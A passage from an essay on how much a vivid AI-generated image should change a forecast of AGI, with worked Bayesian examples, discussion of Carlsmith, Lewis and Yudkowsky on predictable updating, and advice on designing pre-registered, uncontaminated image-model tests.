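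Even a clear outcome would be limited evidence about the quality of a forecast. Suppose the withdrawn post had given a well-defined event a 30% probability and a critic had given it 10%. If the event happened, the likelihood ratio would be 0.3/0.1 = 3 in favor of the post's forecast. If it didn't, the ratio would be 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, in favor of the critic's. Neither result would show that the post's forecast was based on good reasons, let alone that DALL-E 2 was one of them.

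None of these forecasters predicted a date for AGI from generated images alone. Alexander and Vitor bet only on what image models could do. Cotra based her estimate on language models, and the estimate in the withdrawn post stayed the same without DALL-E 2. The surviving predictions from 2022 therefore don't directly test the feeling that an uncanny image means AGI is close. The people who had that feeling and were right about AI's general progress had usually been looking at other evidence too.

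## How much should an impression change a forecast?

None of the 2022 forecasters recorded how much a generated picture alone had changed their forecasts. Anyone willing to guess a few probabilities can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much it should have. The numbers in the following example are illustrations, not measurements.

### A picture and a test

Suppose a viewer who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years is about to try a new image model. She thinks the first picture will astonish her with probability 0.9 if AGI is that close, and 0.7 if it isn't, because image generation could be advancing quickly on its own. If the picture does astonish her, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, which raises her odds from 0.25 to 0.32 and her forecast from 20% to about 24%.

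Suppose she had instead fixed a test in advance and expected the model to pass it with probability 0.8 if AGI is close and 0.4 if it isn't. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 2 and would raise her probability that AGI is close to 33%. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6 and would lower it to about 8%.

| Outcome | How likely she thought it was | Forecast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The picture astonishes her | 74% | 24.3% |
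| The picture is dull | 26% | 7.7% |
| The model passes the test | 48% | 33.3% |
| The model fails the test | 52% | 7.7% |

For the test, 0.48 × 33.3% + 0.52 × 7.7% = 20%, which is the probability she started with. The weighted average of her probabilities after the two possible outcomes for the picture is also 20%.

The astonishing picture raises her forecast less than a passed test would because she expected to be astonished either way. But by her own probabilities, a dull picture should have lowered her forecast as much as a failed test. If she would have blamed a dull picture on bad luck and tried again, she didn't really hold those probabilities, and the astonishing picture should raise her forecast by less than four points.

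Her updated forecast depends mostly on the 0.7. If she lowers it to 0.5, her forecast after seeing the same picture is 31%, and if she raises it to 0.85, her forecast is only 21%. By late 2026 the figure should be close to 0.9, because striking pictures have been common for years and would keep appearing even if the rest of AI stalled.

People probably change their forecasts too much in response to evidence this weak. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) showed 500 participants a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and one with more diamonds, and asked how likely it was to have come from each. Participants underreacted to strong signals and overreacted to weak ones, treating very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. They overreacted when a card had less than a 3/5 chance of matching its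 deck's main suit, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The picture's ratio of 1.29 is below that point and the test's ratio of 2 is above it, so a typical person would overreact to the picture and underreact to the test. Treating the picture as twice as strong means squaring its ratio, which would raise the viewer's forecast to 29%.

Judging cards is very different from judging generated images, but Augenblick and colleagues found the same pattern among basketball fans judging how a basket changes a game, and in betting and options markets. They expect it wherever people know which way the evidence points but not how strong it is. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* offers limited attention as a possible explanation, in which people start from the strength they have learned to expect and adjust only partway. With an eerie picture, it is also unclear whether the evidence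 points toward or away from progress.

### Chosen, shared and repeated pictures

The 24% assumes that the viewer made one picture herself and counted it once. Most people come across generated images in other ways, and the table shows how much this matters, using the same illustrative numbers.

| What happened | Forecast without a correction | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The developer showed her the best of four pictures | 24% | 20% |
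| Ten people, including her, were astonished by the same picture | 76% | 26% |
| Two pictures from the same model astonished her | 29% | 26% |

The developer's choice weakens the evidence here, as it did with the best of 300 clips. The best of four pictures would astonish her with probability 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999 if AGI is close and 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.9919 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.01. Abram Demski's general rule for selected evidence, in *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, is to work out how convincing it should look given the selection, then update on the difference between that and what you see. Demski used to ignore such evidence altogether, but came to think this was a mistake because it throws away real information.

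Under the same rule, a dull picture is worse news if it was the best of four. The ratio is then 0.0001/0.0081, or 1/81, compared with 1/3 for a single dull picture. I wouldn't take the 1/81 literally, because the calculation treats the four pictures as independent. If a model's pictures are all about equally good, the developer gains little by choosing among them, so the correction is smaller whether the chosen picture is impressive or dull.

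Multiplying by 1.29 ten times gives 76%, but this wrongly treats ten people's reactions to one picture as separate evidence. Suppose a good picture astonishes 95% of people and a mediocre one 20%. To match the viewer's original probabilities of astonishment, 0.9 if AGI is close and 0.7 if it isn't, the picture must have a 14/15 chance of being good in the first case and a 2/3 chance in the second. Ten astonished people make it practically certain that the picture is good, but their reactions provide no other evidence about AGI. The ratio is therefore (14/15)/(2/3) = 1.4, which gives 26%, and more reactions to the same picture would not raise it noticeably.

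A second picture from the same model needs a ratio that takes the first into account:

P(second | AGI close, first) / P(second | AGI not close, first).

Suppose the same figures describe the model, so that a good model astonishes people 95% of the time. After seeing one astonishing picture, the viewer should expect another with probability 0.94 if AGI is close and 0.88 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a second astonishing picture is therefore only 1.07, which raises her forecast by about one point.

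In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein argue that people fail to recognize how strong two weak signals of a rare event are together. Suppose an event has a 1% chance, and two independent signals are each 10 times as likely if it happens as if it doesn't. One signal raises the probability to about 9%, and both raise it to about 50%. Someone who averaged the two would stay at 9%. So a picture, a mathematical proof and a finished freelance project from separately built systems deserve more weight together than three pictures from one system.

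### Conservation of expected evidence

The outcomes of the viewer's test averaged back to 20% because they had to. In *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, Yudkowsky states the rule: the probability you expect to hold after seeing the evidence, averaged over what you might see, must equal the probability you hold now. The proof splits the hypothesis H into the cases where the evidence E turns up and the cases where it doesn't:

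P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not-E) × P(not-E).

If seeing some evidence would raise the forecast, not seeing it has to lower it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of people condemned as witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The courts took an evil life as proof that a woman was a witch, and a good life too, since witches were thought to try to appear virtuous. Someone who counts both eeriness and awe as signs of AGI makes the same mistake unless a bad picture would have lowered their estimate. A listener who hears only half of such reasoning can't catch the mistake, and Yudkowsky thinks this is why scientists write down their predictions in advance.

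You can often predict which way your forecast will move, although people sometimes take the rule to mean that you can't. Before the viewer saw the picture, her forecast had a 74% chance of rising by about four points and a 26% chance of falling by about twelve. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, gives the example of a forecaster who thinks Emmanuel Macron has a 60% chance of winning an election. The next piece of news will probably favor Macron and raise the forecast to 63%, but it might lower it to 54%. The expected change is zero if good news is twice as likely as bad.

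Forecasts with a deadline also tend to drift. If the viewer's 20% comes from an equal risk in each of the ten years, one year without AGI or any other relevant news should leave her at about 18%, with the deadline unchanged. Lewis was partly answering Yudkowsky, who had mocked slow, predictable updating and said a sane person's beliefs would follow "a random epistemic walk". In 2022, the dates Metaculus forecast for AGI kept getting earlier. By Lewis's argument, that alone is poor evidence that the forecasters were irrational.

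### Expecting to be shaken

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at Open Philanthropy, applied the rule to people's reactions to new models in "Predictable updating about AI risk" (2023). He had noticed that each impressive release worried people who had not been worried before. Becoming more worried makes sense if the release surprised them, but some of them had expected AI to improve about that fast. His essay is about the probability that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to forecasts of AGI.

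In his main example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6, which was hypothetical at the time, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their risk estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But from a distance the danger feels unreal, so they might guess 20% and 10% instead, which gives 18%, and then jump to 50% when they meet a scary smart GPT-6. Such a person could lose money predictably. Today they would agree that, if GPT-6 turns out scary smart, they will sell a ticket for $30 that pays $100 in a catastrophe. They expect to value the ticket at $20 by then, but they will actually value it at $50.

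The viewer in the earlier example puts the chance of AGI within ten years at 20%. Suppose she is 90% sure that next year's image model will astonish her, and she expects to feel at that moment that the chance is 50%. If she trusts that feeling, her forecast should already be at least 0.9 × 50% = 45%. If she still thinks 20% is right, she is predicting that she will overreact, so she should plan not to trust the feeling when it comes.

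Carlsmith also says that you should never assign more than a 1/x chance to your probability growing x-fold. If the viewer had a 60% chance of one day raising her forecast to 40%, the average of her possible future forecasts would be at least 24%, even if all the others were zero.

He thinks he broke this rule himself. In a 2021 report he gave a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of AI by then, which implies a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. But when he imagined facing machines that could outthink people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate.

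Carlsmith agrees with Lewis that the direction of an update can be predictable. In one of his examples, which he credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat on a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. A mile downstream there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. You expect not to see it, in which case your risk will rise to 10%, though you will still expect to survive. Someone who thinks AGI is likely and probably safe could similarly expect to become more worried as it approaches, but only by a limited amount.

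### Gut feeling and abstract argument

Much of the essay is about why the jump happens. Carlsmith had accepted the arguments about AI risk for years without feeling afraid, and he used to treat that calm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He still thinks a gut feeling can be a useful warning, but he gives it less weight now, partly because he noticed what it responds to.

In April 2023 he opened a paper about 25 AI agents living together in a simulated town that resembled the video game *The Sims*. When he saw its picture of the town, he felt more inclined to believe that we all live in a simulation. But a friend had told him months earlier that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, and he hadn't doubted it. The picture made the idea vivid but gave him little new information. A viewer who already knew that image models were improving, and who felt that AGI was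 closer after seeing a generated image of an astronaut, may have had a similar experience.

It is unclear whether the earlier, calmer judgment or the later, shaken one deserves more trust. Someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, and shouldn't raise their estimate for that reason. But Carlsmith would trust a soldier over a journalist to know what a casualty means, even if the journalist has the more accurate count. With AI, he usually sides with his future self, who will have seen more.

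The fear of flying seems the closer comparison for a generated picture. The picture is vivid but gives very little information about anything beyond itself. A user who spends a week giving an AI agent real work learns what it can and can't do, so a change of mind after that week deserves more weight.

### Objections to all this arithmetic

Carlsmith himself raises the objection that the earlier forecast may have been careless. Someone pressed for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰ a second later. They gave the first number only to end the conversation, but if it were a real forecast, the change would mean they had just seen something they thought had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. Most people's AGI forecasts are better than that, but few come with worked-out expectations about future evidence. So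 Carlsmith warns against sticking close to an old number for the sake of consistency. If the viewer sees the picture and realizes that her 20% was careless, she should correct it by as much as it needs, without counting the picture as evidence for the correction.

A more technical objection is that the rule assumes people know what they have learned. *Updating for Externalists* discusses the view that you can have evidence without being sure you have it. It reports an argument by Salow that if such people update in the ordinary way, they could design experiments guaranteed to raise their confidence in anything, true or false. The paper concludes that they need a different updating rule. This matters for impressions because a viewer may not know whether she reacted to the hand, the lighting or a colleague's excitement. Recording the evidence as "I was astonished" rather than "the model understands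 hands" helps, since she can be much surer of the former.

In *Against learning from dramatic events*, Alexander, who made the bet about DALL-E 2, goes further than Carlsmith. He thinks people should estimate beforehand how often dramatic events happen and then barely react when one does. In his example, someone thinks there is about a 21% chance that a lab leak will cause a pandemic in any given decade. Learning that COVID came from a lab would raise this to 27.5%, and learning that it didn't would lower it to 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably want to ban it at 20% too.

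Alexander makes exceptions for events that seemed almost impossible or that expose a flaw in someone's understanding of the world. The picture of an astronaut on a horse could have been such an event in 2022 for someone who was sure machines would never draw from imagination, but not for a researcher who had read the earlier papers. Alexander also thinks dramatic events matter for coordination even when they are weak evidence, much as fire alarms do in Yudkowsky's account. So a famous picture could be a good occasion to campaign for AI regulation even if it gives little reason to change a forecast.

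A forecast can still change. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that a rational person who follows AI closely could change their estimate by a percentage point in most weeks, though it advises against trying to do so. Raising a forecast by one or even four points after seeing a picture is reasonable if other pictures would have lowered it.

### Turning an impression into evidence

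Suppose someone sees a generated photograph of a cluttered desk and feels that the program understands how objects relate to each other. "Understands" is too vague to test, so to learn anything about AGI from this impression, they have to name a specific ability, such as assigning the right attributes and relations to the right objects in scenes the program hasn't seen.

Next they should write down what would count against it. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* (2023) offers a useful format. For each topic, it lists the question, the expected answer with a probability, what would violate the expectation, and how much a violation should matter. In one entry, the author predicted that Google's Gemini would be about as good as GPT-4, and would have been surprised by an average difference of more than ten percentage points across many benchmarks. If Gemini was much better, the author planned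 to become slightly more confident that AGI was near, and if it was much worse, slightly less. The author also worried that committing to these updates could make it harder to respond properly to something unforeseen, so it seems sensible to follow the plan by default and require a written reason for departing from it.

The tester should choose the prompts and the judges before anybody sees a picture. The judges shouldn't know which model made which picture or have money on the result, because a person who wants to see a bell, as in the five-prompt bet, may well see one. The tester should then generate a fixed number of pictures and count all of them.

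Here is what that could look like with 20 new prompts and one picture for each. Suppose a model with the ability gets each scene right 80% of the time, and a model that only imitates familiar scenes does so 60% of the time. If 16 of the 20 are right, the likelihood ratio in favor of the ability is

(0.8/0.6)¹⁶ × (0.2/0.4)⁴ = 6.2.

Even the ratio of 6.2 applies only to whether the model has the ability, not to whether AGI is near. Suppose the viewer thinks a model would have this ability by now with probability 0.8 if AGI is within ten years and 0.4 if it isn't. Her ratio for AGI is then (0.8 × 6.2 + 0.2) / (0.4 × 6.2 + 0.6), or about 1.7, which raises her forecast from 20% to 30%. Certainty that the model had the ability would raise it only to 33%, so a longer test would add very little. She would learn more by testing an ability more closely tied to general intelligence.

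She should record all these probabilities before the test and score them afterwards, because it is easy to mistake being ahead of the crowd for being right. Lewis imagines ten events that the consensus correctly puts at 90% each, and a forecaster who says 99% for all of them. Nine of the events happen, so the consensus moves toward the forecaster nine times out of ten. But the forecaster's Brier score, a measure of squared error, is worse than the consensus score, at 0.196 against 0.180. Someone who said in 2022 that the pictures meant AGI was close, and then saw other forecasts move toward theirs, needs a longer record before claiming foresight.

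### The least impressive impossible thing

A good way for skeptics to find out what would count against their view is to answer the question Yudkowsky put to the panel of researchers: what is the least impressive thing you are very confident AI can't do within two years? Because the question asks for a modest feat, the answer shows where the person thinks the limits are, and it can be checked fairly soon. Yudkowsky thinks anyone who can say what AI won't do in ten years should have plenty of answers for two.

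A 2022 forum thread, *What's the least impressive thing GPT-4 won't be able to do*, collected predictions about a model that OpenAI had not yet released. One person was about 90% confident that GPT-4 could not learn a new board game from its rules and play as well as an average beginner. Another was 85% confident that it would fail to recognize a figure drawn in text characters, and a third was 65% confident that it would fail to reverse short strings of English. After the release, someone reported asking GPT-4 for a word made from the letters of "Croatia" and getting "carotid", although "Croatia" has no D.

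The question is harder than it sounds because abilities appear in an order that has little to do with how difficult they seem, as the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *gpt-4 prediction*. GPT-3 had to be larger to do fairly simple arithmetic than to translate skillfully between many pairs of languages. Nostalgebraist was tempted to answer "Morse code", which no earlier GPT model could manage, but a wrong answer may show only that someone misjudged the difficulty of one task. A list of ten answers is therefore more informative than one.

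People who are easily impressed can use the opposite question. *What's the Most Impressive Thing That GPT-4 Could Plausibly Do?* asked for feats that GPT-4 had about a 5% chance of achieving, and distinguished impressive feats from surprising ones. Reversing a long text would have been surprising but not impressive. Surprise matters more for a forecast. A dull feat that seemed very unlikely unless AGI was close could change a forecast much more than a beautiful picture that everyone expected.

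### When the test becomes public

Suppose companies train on the viewer's prompts, as Marcus said could have happened with the five-prompt bet, and this raises the chance of a pass to 0.95 if AGI is close and 0.9 if it isn't. A pass then raises her forecast from 20% to only 21%, rather than to 33% as before. This can happen without cheating, because people post prompts and pictures online and companies collect training data from the web.

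In April 2026 Willison, who tests models by asking them to draw a pelican on a bicycle, approved of a project by Steve Cosman to pollute training data with mislabeled pictures, including a bear on a snowboard under the heading "Pelican Riding a Bicycle". He added that most of the drawings he had published himself would probably pollute the data too. It was a joke, but a model that learned from such pages could get worse at drawing pelicans for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

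Swapping animals and vehicles can't reveal whether a model was trained on drawing in general, so a better defense is to write many different kinds of prompts, keep them private, and pick some at random after the model comes out. However, outsiders can't check a private test until the tester publishes it, and then it is no longer private. A prompt typed into a company's website may also end up in the company's training data, so a careful tester uses each prompt only once.
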